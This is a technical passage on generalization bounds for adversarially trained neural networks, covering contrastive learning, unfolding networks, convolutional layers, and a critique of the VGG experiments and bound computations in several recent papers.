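With more classes, the perturbation-cover bound in the middle column is smaller, but this depends on keeping γ = 1. The bound falls because the longest row is ten times shorter and the network is less sensitive to the attack, so a coarser list of perturbations is enough. Shorter rows also mean smaller scores, and if the margins shrink in the same proportion, γ must be 0.1 to keep the same robust margin error rate on the training data. The middle column then becomes the right-hand one, because dividing both the last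 matrix and γ by 10 leaves every ramp loss unchanged.

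## Adapting the argument to other losses and architectures

For a new loss or a new kind of network, three steps of the weight-cover proof have to be redone. Suppose a network's P parameters form a vector θ in a ball of radius r, and changing θ to θ̂ changes the ordinary loss by at most A‖θ − θ̂‖ at every allowed input. If the comparison lemma applies, the adversarial loss changes by no more than this either, and the volume estimate gives

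ln N(ζ) ≤ P ln(3rA/ζ).

One therefore has to check that the lemma still holds, find A and count P. A crude estimate of A loosens the bound only slightly, because A appears inside a logarithm. The range of the loss matters more, because it multiplies the result of Dudley's integral.

### A loss that compares several images

Contrastive learning trains a network without labels. Each training example consists of an image x, a similar image x⁺ and a randomly drawn image x⁻. The network f turns an image into a vector of m_L features and is trained to make the score f(x)·(f(x⁺) − f(x⁻)) large. In *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, Zou and Liu (2023) let an attacker change x but not the other two images. The adversarial loss is φ of the lowest score the attacker can reach, where φ is non-increasing and Λ-Lipschitz.

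The attacker has the same ball around x for every network, so the comparison lemma supplies a common input x̄ as before. The new difficulty is that replacing f by a cover network f̂ changes both factors of the score. Let G = M₁M₂⋯M_L be the product of the Frobenius bounds. Then f(x̄) has length at most B̃G, and f(x⁺) − f(x⁻) has length at most 2BG. Swapping the layers one at a time in each factor gives

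change in the score ≤ 4BB̃G² Σ δ_j/M_j.

The bound of Zou and Liu for the Frobenius norm is accordingly of order ΛBB̃G²√(LP/n), with their usual dimension factor in the input sizes. Finishing the calculation as for classification improves √L to √ln L:

Rad(H̃) ≤ 24ΛBB̃G² √( P(ln(6L) + 1)/n ).

The extra images affect the bound through the second factor of BG. For a network with 784 inputs, a hidden layer of 100 units and 100 features, with n = 60,000, Λ = B = 1, B̃ = 1.1 and both norms equal to 1, the contrastive bound is 60, compared with 27 for a classification loss with the same number of weights and layers. If both norms are 2, the bounds rise to 957 and 107. The contrastive bound rises more because it contains the square of the product of norms.

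Using more than one random image per example need not raise the bound. The hinge loss, max{0, 1 − score}, extends to several random images by taking the lowest of their scores, which changes by no more than the largest change in any one score. Zou and Liu prove their network theorems for a single random image.

Their bound for the (1,∞) norm contains a much larger factor, d^(1 − 1/p) m₁m₂⋯m_L, the product of all the layer widths and a power of the input dimension. The output width m_L can replace this whole factor. The inner product of two feature vectors is at most m_L times the product of their largest coordinates, and the (1,∞) norms control the largest coordinate through every layer without any width factor. For the network above under an ℓ∞ attack, this lowers the factor from 7.84 million to 100.

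Zou and Liu also connect the contrastive loss to later classification. Let τ be the probability that two randomly drawn classes coincide. For the network that minimises the adversarial contrastive training loss, they bound the average adversarial risk of the best linear two-class classifier on its features by

(contrastive adversarial risk − τφ(0) + generalization term)/(1 − τ).

With ten equally common classes τ is 0.1, so the division makes the generalization term only 11% larger.

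The experiments used a small convolutional network that learned features from CIFAR-10 with a penalty on the Frobenius norms of its layers. They covered two attacks at two radii, with three penalty strengths each. In eleven of these twelve comparisons, the penalty changed accuracy under attack by between −0.02 and +1.6 percentage points. In the twelfth, it raised accuracy under attack from 45.9% to 55.6%, but accuracy on clean images also rose by 12 points in the same run. The runs without the penalty already used weight decay, which also shrinks the norms. These results give mild support to penalising norms, but they do not test the bound, because the published table contains accuracies, not generalization gaps.

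### Networks that unfold an algorithm

Compressed sensing reconstructs a signal x with D coordinates from fewer than D noisy linear measurements y. It relies on a matrix W for which Wx has few large entries. A standard algorithm alternates linear steps with soft thresholding, which moves every coordinate towards zero by a fixed amount and stops at zero. An unfolding network treats L iterations of such an algorithm as L layers and learns W from data.

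*Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks* (Kouni, 2025) studies a network of this kind called ADMM-DAD. Its layers all share one N × D matrix W, with N > D, so the number of parameters is ND regardless of depth.

The theorem's bound covers only the ℓ2 version of FGSM, not the true maximum. This attack takes a single step of length ε in the direction in which the squared reconstruction error rises fastest at y. The comparison lemma does not apply to it, so Kouni has to show that a small change in W moves the attack only slightly. Like the earlier work of Gao and Wang, the proof assumes that the gradient always has length at least some κ > 0.

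A long gradient can still change direction abruptly, and soft thresholding has the kinks that make this possible. Consider the losses

h_t(v) = v₁ + 2ρ(v₂ + t)

for t = 0.01 and t = −0.01, attacked from v = 0 with a step of length 1. The gradient has length at least 1 everywhere, and the two losses never differ by more than 0.04. For t = −0.01 the gradient at 0 is (1, 0), and the attack finds a loss of 1. For t = 0.01 the gradient is (1, 2), and the attack finds a loss of 2.26. In ADMM-DAD, the same kind of jump can occur when a small change in W carries a coordinate across the threshold. The Lipschitz theorem therefore needs a further condition that excludes such crossings.

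If the loss used the true maximum over perturbations, the comparison lemma would make both conditions on the gradient unnecessary. The proof would need only the Lipschitz constant of the reconstruction with respect to W, with the perturbed measurement held fixed.

Let β bound the squared spectral norm of W, B_out the length of the reconstructions, and Lip the Lipschitz constant of the attacked reconstructions in W. With these quantities, Kouni bounds the gap by a confidence term plus a term of order

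√(ND/n) · √( 1 + ln(1 + 2√β Lip/(√n B_out)) ).

Lip grows exponentially with L and linearly with ε. The logarithm turns the product in Lip into a sum, so the theorem gives a bound of roughly √(N(L + ln(1 + ε))/n). A corollary simplifies this to √(NL ln(1 + ε)/n), which cannot be right for weak attacks because it would make the gap zero when ε = 0.

Kouni presents the result as tighter than earlier bounds that contain a product of norms. The theorem avoids this product by assuming bounded reconstructions and treating B_out as a constant, although the paper estimates that the size of the reconstructions grows exponentially with L. The weight cover for classification has the same advantage once the loss is bounded and Dudley's integral has an upper limit of ½.

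The experiments compared ADMM-DAD with ISTA-net, an unfolding network whose matrix is square and orthogonal. Both had ten layers and reconstructed greyscale CIFAR-10 images under FGSM attacks, with N = 10D for ADMM-DAD. The table gives the mean squared error on attacked test images and its absolute difference from the training error.

| ε | Test error, ADMM-DAD | Test error, ISTA-net | Gap, ADMM-DAD | Gap, ISTA-net |
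|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.000018 | 0.0070 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.000041 | 0.0055 |
| 1 | 0.034 | 0.229 | 0.000116 | 0.0015 |

Kouni reads the growth of ADMM-DAD's gap as confirmation of the theory, but the growth agrees only with the corollary, whose formula does not follow from the theorem. From the weakest attack to the strongest, the gap grows by a factor of 6.4. The corollary predicts a factor of 8.3, while the theorem predicts almost no growth. The parameter count also wrongly predicts a larger gap for ADMM-DAD than for ISTA-net. ISTA-net's matrix has a tenth as many entries, yet its gap is between 13 and 390 times larger.

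In further tests, the gap grew similarly under ten-step projected gradient descent, an attack the theorem does not cover. Increasing N lowered the test error with and without an attack, although the bound on the gap grows like √N. With D = 1,024 and N = 10,240, there are 10.5 million weights for 50,000 images, and √(ND/n) is already 14.5.

### Training only the last layer under attack

If the first layer of a two-layer network stays fixed, only the output weights need a cover. Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2025), in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, use this to work out how many samples robust regression needs. They assume that the expected target depends on the input only through a few directions. Their algorithm trains the first layer in the ordinary way to find these directions, then freezes it and trains the output weights on fresh samples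 to minimize the true worst-case loss under ℓ2 perturbations.

The paper justifies the split with a theorem about the best possible predictor. Suppose the coordinates along the relevant directions, together with the target, are independent of the remaining coordinates. Then averaging any predictor over the remaining coordinates never increases its adversarial risk under squared loss, so the relevant directions are sufficient for robust prediction. The paper shows by example that this result can fail for ℓ∞ attacks, where the best linear predictor may point in a different direction from the target.

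After the first phase, the class consists of the networks

f(x) = Σ a_j ρ(⟨w_j, x⟩ + b_j), with ‖a‖₁ ≤ r_a,

where the m hidden vectors w_j have length 1 and do not change. Let S bound the root mean square of ⟨w_j, x⟩ + b_j over the sample, for every hidden unit j. For a Λ-Lipschitz loss, the paper's covering bound for the ReLU is essentially

ln N(ζ) ≤ CΛ²r_a²(S² + ε²) ln(2m)/ζ²,

where C is an absolute constant. The comparison step is the usual one, and Maurey's lemma supplies sparse output weights.

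The printed proof has the same gap as the one in *Bridging the Gap*, because its sparse weights are chosen for fixed perturbations. Sparsifying the weight vector independently of the hidden units would close the gap but add a factor of √m to the complexity bound, because the output vector of m units can be √m times as long as one unit's output.

A different repair, which is not in the paper, avoids this factor. Draw k hidden units at random, with probabilities proportional to |a_j|, and average them with the appropriate signs. The error at x + v is then a random function of the perturbation v. Attaching random signs σ_t to the k terms at most doubles its expected largest value, and contraction removes the ReLU at the cost of another factor of 2. What remains is linear in v, and its largest value over the ball is at most

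(r_a/k) · ( |Σ σ_t(⟨w_t, x⟩ + b_t)| + ε‖Σ σ_t w_t‖ ).

Both sums grow like √k, so the error is of order r_a(S + ε)/√k for all perturbations at once. Kahane's inequality converts the expected value into a root mean square, and the published covering number holds up to a constant.

The input dimension no longer appears in the bound because S replaces the B̃ of earlier bounds. A standard Gaussian input in 10,000 dimensions has length about 100, but its component along any fixed unit vector is typically about 1. This improvement depends on freezing the first layer, because a vector w_j chosen after seeing the sample could line up with individual inputs.

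The squared loss is neither bounded nor Lipschitz, so Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues cut it off at a threshold and bound the remainder separately, using the thin tails of the data. They conclude that the sample size for the adversarial phase does not depend on d. When the inputs are Gaussian and the target is a polynomial in one direction, the whole procedure needs a number of samples proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors, because it has to find that direction. Without the restriction to polynomial predictors, the sample size for the adversarial phase can grow exponentially with the number of relevant directions.

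The simulations used 100 inputs, 100 hidden units and an attack radius of 1. Adversarial test error was considerably lower when training started from the true direction, or from a first layer trained without attacks, than when all layers were trained adversarially from a random start. This supports the order of training in the algorithm but provides little evidence about the size of the covering bound.

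### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of an image. A layer with 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels over three colour channels has 1,728 weights. The matrix that applies this layer to a 32 × 32 image has 65,536 rows, 3,072 columns and about 201 million entries, nearly all of them zeros or repeated weights.

The weight cover only needs to cover the 1,728 filter weights. The large matrix depends linearly on these weights, so its spectral norm is also a norm on them, and the volume estimate holds in any norm. Filters whose matrix has spectral norm at most s_j therefore have a cover of at most (3s_j/δ_j)^1,728 elements. The comparison lemma and the layer-by-layer swap need no change, and max-pooling over separate patches does not increase distances. The spectral version of the weight-cover theorem therefore holds for convolutional networks under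 attack, with P now the number of distinct weights. For the layer above, √P falls by a factor of 341. The Frobenius version gains less, because each filter weight appears up to 1,024 times in the large matrix, so the matrix's norm can be up to 32 times the norm of the filters.

Ledent and colleagues prove a bound for convolutional networks on clean inputs that depends on norms instead of a parameter count. Each filter contributes once to the norm of its layer, however often the layer applies it. In their theorem for one convolutional and one fully connected layer, the largest Euclidean norm of any patch also replaces the norm of the whole image. With a root-mean-square pixel value of ½, a 3 × 3 colour patch has norm 2.6 and a CIFAR-10 image has norm 27.7. A factor that can be as large as the square root of the number of positions left after pooling offsets part of this saving.

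The norm-based bound for clean inputs contrasts with one by Long and Sedghi, also for clean inputs, which grows with the square root of the number of parameters but contains the spectral norms only inside a logarithm. The norm-based bound shrinks to zero as the weights approach their initial values, while the parameter count stays the same.

One could derive a norm-based bound under attack from the perturbation cover of Mustafa and colleagues, but it would again contain a factor of about √d. Using patches would also increase the relative effect of an ℓ2 attack. With radius 0.5, such an attack can increase the norm of the whole image by at most 2%, but it can increase the norm of a single patch by 19% if the entire perturbation falls on that patch. An ℓ∞ attack of radius 8/255 can increase the norm of a typical patch by at most 6%, the same proportion as for the whole image.

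## Computing a bound for a trained network and judging it

The theorems so far concern classes of networks fixed before training. To apply one to a trained network, we have to choose the class after seeing the weights, and correcting for that choice loosens the bound.

### From measured norms to a guarantee

For the ramp loss and the weight cover, the calculation has four steps.

1. *Measure the norms and the margin.* Compute the norm of every weight matrix, attack every training image and record the resulting margins. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* sets γ to the 5th percentile of these margins.
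2. *Pay for choosing the limits after training.* Prepare a grid of possible limits in advance, divide the allowed failure probability among them, and use the smallest limit that the trained network satisfies.
3. *Insert the training error.* This is the robust margin error rate. If γ is the 5th percentile, it is about 5%, even for a network that misclassifies only 0.02% of its attacked training images.
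4. *Add the other terms.* These are twice the bound on Rad(H̃) and the confidence term.

The paper skips the second step. It sets each M_j to the norm of the trained matrix and calls the result the tightest possible bound for that network. But the theorem requires limits M_j that do not depend on the training data.

For the weight cover, the correction adds little to the bound. Rescaling the layers against one another, or the last layer together with γ, leaves every ramp loss unchanged, so a grid is needed only for the ratio M₁M₂⋯M_L/γ. A grid from 1 to 10²⁰ in steps of 1% has about 4,600 values. Each value gets a failure probability of δ/4,600, which adds ln 4,600 ≈ 8.4 to the logarithm in the confidence term. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, the confidence term rises from 0.022 to 0.035. Rounding the ratio up to the next grid value raises the complexity term by at most 1%.

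The sparse cover also needs a grid for the ratio a_j/s_j in every layer. For five layers of width 1,000, this brings the confidence term to about 0.066, which is still small.

The training error in step 3 is a bigger problem, because projected gradient descent gives only a lower bound on it. If the attack makes 5% of the images fall short of γ when the true share is 12%, the computed guarantee is 7 percentage points too low and therefore invalid, even if the rest of the calculation is correct.

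A valid calculation needs an upper limit on how much the attack can lower each training image's margin. The network's Lipschitz constant Lip gives one, because a perturbation of Euclidean length η lowers the margin by at most √2·Lip·η. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews ways to estimate this constant. The simplest is to multiply the layers' Lipschitz constants. For an ℓ∞ attack of radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, η can reach 1.74. An image with a clean margin of 8 is then guaranteed to keep a margin of 5 only if Lip is at most 1.2, and the product of the layers' constants is usually far larger.

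Other methods in the survey, such as convex relaxations, are meant to give tighter estimates. A tighter estimate for the trained network can improve the training term, but it cannot replace the product of norms in the complexity term, because that term has to hold for every network in the class.

### The covers compared on one network

The covers use different norms, so how they rank depends on the weight matrices. Suppose a network has five 1000 × 1000 layers with independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/1000, roughly as before training. Each matrix then has spectral norm about 2, Frobenius norm about 32, (2,1) norm about 1,000 and entrywise ℓ1 norm about 25,000.

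The figures in the table, which no paper reports, come from putting these norms into the formulas, with n = 50,000, γ = 1, clean inputs of length 1 and an ℓ∞ attack that can move an input by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.1.

| Cover | Main term in the bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| Weight cover, Frobenius norms | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Perturbation cover, with C = 768 | 4.2 × 10⁸ |
| Sparse cover | 2.2 × 10⁷ |
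| Weight cover, spectral norms | 3.3 × 10⁴ |
| Weight cover, spectral norms, integral stopped at ½ | 353 |

All five bounds are vacuous, but comparing them shows which norms make the bound largest. The two weight covers in the first and fourth rows differ by a factor of (32/2)⁵, about a million, because each layer contributes a factor equal to the ratio of its Frobenius norm to its spectral norm.

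The sparse cover gives a larger bound than the spectral weight cover because a_j/s_j is about 12,600, more than twelve times the width. For equal layers of width m, the sparse bound contains L^(3/2)·a_j/s_j where the weight-cover bound has m√(L ln(3L)). The ratio a_j/s_j is large because dense matrices have many small entries that add up in the ℓ1 norm without stretching any input much.

The order reverses when the matrices are nearly sparse. Suppose each layer has only ten nonzero entries, all equal to 1 and in different rows and columns. Then s_j = 1 and a_j = 10, and the sparse cover gives 544 while the spectral weight cover gives 1,017. Stopping the integral at ½ lowers the weight cover's figure to 273, and the sparse cover then gives the smaller figure only if a_j/s_j is below about 5.

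The figure for the perturbation cover is the least certain because Mustafa and colleagues leave C unspecified. The value used here, 768, is the product of three factors in their argument: 24 from Dudley's integral, 8 from the cover of a single layer, and 4 from the ramp loss and the halved radius. With C = 1 the entry would be 5.5 × 10⁵, lower than the entry for the sparse cover.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao and colleagues argue that their sparse bound is strictly tighter than the perturbation bound because the ℓ1 norm is at most √d times the (2,1) norm. The argument applies in this example, where the ratio of the two norms is 25 and √d is 32, but it can fail for hidden layers much wider than the input.

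### The VGG experiments

*Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* measures norms and margins on 88 VGG networks with 11 to 19 layers, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Adversarial training used an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and 20 attack steps. The paper gives four generalization gaps for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Images | Training error | Test error | Gap |
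|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45% |
| Ordinary | Attacked | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Adversarial | Clean | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34% |
| Adversarial | Attacked | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90% |

For every architecture and both datasets, the product of the Frobenius norms was larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training. Margins were somewhat smaller after adversarial training, but most of the difference in the ratio M₁M₂⋯M_L/γ came from the norms. The products exceed 10⁹ on CIFAR-10, and the plots for CIFAR-100 go up to about 10²².

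The CIFAR-100 networks are harder to interpret because, according to the paper, their poor performance makes trends in the norms difficult to analyse. With 50,000 training images, robust accuracy was 19% for VGG-16 and 21% for VGG-19, up from 12% with 10,000 images.

The figure of 10⁹ is the product of the norms alone and excludes the theorem's other factors. The eight convolutional layers of VGG-11 have about 9.2 million distinct weights. With a norm product of 10⁹, a margin of 5 and B̃ = 29.5, the multi-class theorem bounds Rad(H̃) by about 7 × 10¹². Stopping Dudley's integral at ½ reduces this to about 430, which is still more than 800 times too large to be informative. Both bounds assume that the measured norms limit how far each convolutional layer can stretch its input.

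No valid bound for the adversarially trained VGG-19 can be small. Its test error under attack is 58.92%, and its average ramp loss on attacked training images is at most about 5%. If projected gradient descent comes close to the worst-case loss on the training images, the gap between test and training ramp loss is at least about 54 percentage points. Any valid bound for a class containing this network must allow for that gap. Subtracting the confidence term and the test set's sampling error leaves a minimum of about 0.25 for Rad(H̃). Better covering arguments could lower the bound on Rad(H̃) from 430 towards 0.25, but not below it. A small bound would require a network that generalizes better and a class that excludes networks like this one.

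### What the lower bound leaves unexplained

The paper also proves a lower bound. For a suitable dataset and activation, the Rademacher complexity of the worst-case scores is at least of order

(B + ε)M₁M₂⋯M_L/√n.

The proof uses the identity as the activation, so its networks are linear. A similar bound holds for ReLU networks under an ℓ2 attack. Let every training input be the same vector of length B with label −1, and consider networks that use one unit per layer, with the first weight vector pointing along that input. The attacker lengthens the input to B + ε. If t ≤ M₁M₂⋯M_L is the product of the weights, the worst-case score is −t(B + ε). Choosing t as large as possible when the random signs add up to a negative number, and zero otherwise, gives

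Rad ≥ (B + ε)M₁M₂⋯M_L/(2√2·√n).

The bound from the weight-cover theorem is larger than this by a factor of 48√2·√(P ln(3L)), where P is the number of weights. For the earlier network with 88,500 weights, that factor is about 30,000. The unexplained part is of order h√(L ln L), where h is the largest width. It could be a real effect of the attack or a result of covering every weight separately, and we can't tell which from the two bounds.

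The paper calls the remaining factors, including the product of norms, unavoidable. That is true for the scores but not for a classification loss. With a norm product of 10⁹, B + ε = 29.5 and n = 50,000, the lower bound on the complexity of the scores is about 5 × 10⁷, but the complexity of the ramp loss is always at most 0.5. Once the loss has reached 0 or 1, a larger score does not change it, so the lower bound does not show that a bound on classification error has to grow in proportion to the norms.

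### Does a larger bound explain a larger gap?

*Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* uses its bound to explain the VGG-19 results. It writes each upper bound as a constant C times the ratio W = M₁M₂⋯M_L/γ and treats the measured gaps as proportional to these products. The constants are

C_std = B√L/√n for the ordinary loss,

C_adv = (B + ε)h√(L ln L)/√n for the adversarial loss.

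The adversarially trained network has a clean gap of 26.34% and a robust gap of 58.90%. W is the same for both, so the paper attributes the difference to C_adv being larger than C_std, and calls this part of the gap inherent to the adversarial setting. The paper explains the rise in the clean gap, from 10.45% with ordinary training to 26.34% with adversarial training, by the different values of W that the two methods produce.

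The first explanation is inconsistent with the numbers. For L = 19 and h = 512, C_adv is about 900 times C_std, while the robust gap is only 2.2 times the clean gap. Setting ε = 0 makes the two losses identical, but C_adv is still almost 900 times larger. Nearly all of the difference arises because the constants come from different proof methods, C_std from the bound of Golowich and colleagues and C_adv from the weight cover. If we use the weight cover for both losses, the constants differ only by the factor B̃/B, which is about 1.06 for a typical CIFAR-10 image.

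The sparse cover gives the same factor, and from it Xiao and colleagues concluded in 2024 that standard and robust generalization have nearly the same complexity. The other paper, which has the same first author, treats the larger adversarial constant as a cause of the gap, while the 2024 paper nearly removes that constant. Neither conclusion follows from upper bounds alone. A factor of 1.06 also does not explain why the robust gap is more than twice the clean one.

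The size of the gap also depends heavily on the training method. The 2026 paper cites work by Gowal and colleagues and by Rebuffi and colleagues that reduced the gap to about 20 percentage points, with robust accuracy of around 80% in training and 60% on test images. These results come from other networks and training methods, so they are not a controlled comparison with VGG-19, but they make it unlikely that the attack itself accounts for most of a 59-point gap.

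The weight-norm explanation has more support. The norms were consistently larger after adversarial training, and the paper also reports experiments that changed them directly with weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training. The usual weight decay setting lowered both the norm product and the robust gap compared with no weight decay. This is better evidence than a correlation between separately trained networks, although weight decay changes more than the norms.

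Stronger weight decay can narrow the gap between training and test error without improving test error, because it can raise training error. For VGG-16, training error rose as weight decay increased from 0.001 to 0.009. At 0.009 the network failed to learn, with training and test errors both at 90%, the rate of random guessing among ten classes. The norms did not keep shrinking as weight decay increased. The smallest value reported for adversarial training was 6.01 × 10¹², at a weight decay of 0.004, compared with 1.90 × 10¹² for ordinary training. The paper hypothesizes that fitting adversarial examples may require large weights.

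The gap is also not proportional to the norm product across architectures. The plotted norm products grow by several orders of magnitude from VGG-11 to VGG-19, and the gap cannot grow that much because it is at most 1. For VGG-11, raising the norm product from 10⁹ to 10¹⁵ would increase the version of the bound with the integral stopped at ½ only from about 430 to about 530. The much smaller of the two versions of the bound depends almost not at all on weight norms, so one cannot infer what causes the gap from the factors that appear in a formula.

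A correlation between weight norms and the gap can show that large norms are a warning sign among networks trained in similar ways, but not that reducing the norms would reduce the gap or that the bound has the right form. A better test would compare networks with the same architecture and adversarial training error but different norms.

Research on sharpness, the rise in loss when the weights are perturbed, gives a reason for caution, because a small change in a measure's definition can reverse its correlation. In experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) found rank correlations between 0.14 and 0.28 for one average-case measure, but between −0.31 and −0.50 for an adaptive version of it. These experiments did not concern weight norms or robust error. Even in ordinary training, though, norms may not be the best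 predictor. *Minimum sharpness* (2021) cites a large experiment by Jiang and colleagues in which sharpness correlated more strongly with the generalization gap than other measures.

### Informative guarantees by other methods

The simplest informative guarantee uses test images. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) describes Langford's test-set bound as a principled way to certify a model. If nobody used the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images to train or select the network, its error rate on them differs from its expected error only by sampling noise. The adversarially trained VGG-19 has a test error of 58.92%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard concentration bound, adds 1.5 percentage points for sampling noise, so the expected error is below 60.4% with 99% confidence. If someone had picked the network as the best of 88 by test error, this allowance would rise only to 2.1 points.

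This guarantee holds only for the attack used in the test. A guarantee against every allowed perturbation would need a certified upper limit on the error for each test image. The test-set bound also doesn't explain why the network generalizes badly, which was the purpose of covering bounds.

PAC-Bayes bounds can use the training data alone. They apply to a network drawn at random from a distribution Q, which may depend on the training data. They grow with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q is from a distribution P fixed in advance. A PAC-Bayes bound can therefore be small if training does not move Q far from P, whereas a covering bound has to allow for every network in the class. According to *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, recent informative bounds for ordinary losses commonly rely on this framework.

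In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao and colleagues describe PAC-Bayes bounds as less tight than Rademacher bounds, citing Bartlett and colleagues. That comparison dates from 2017, when the PAC-Bayes bound for deep networks, like the Rademacher bound, was a formula in the weight norms. It does not show how small a PAC-Bayes bound can be when one optimises Q and P numerically.

The closest result for adversarial risk is in a 2024 paper by Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, cited in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025). According to its title, the 2024 paper gives non-vacuous bounds for stochastic neural networks, whose weights are random. Such bounds do not directly cover a single network with fixed weights, such as the VGG-19 above.

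Other recent work changes the model or returns to properties of the weights:

- *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) computes PAC-Bayes certificates on real data, but only for linear models, and concedes that they may appear conservative.
- *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) proves a margin-based bound for a vote among randomly perturbed networks. The bound includes a certified radius within which the vote does not change, and the paper uses it to motivate a penalty on spectral norms.
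- *S2O* (2026) derives a PAC-Bayes bound on robust error for ReLU networks that takes correlations between weights into account, through the determinant and spectral norm of their correlation matrices.
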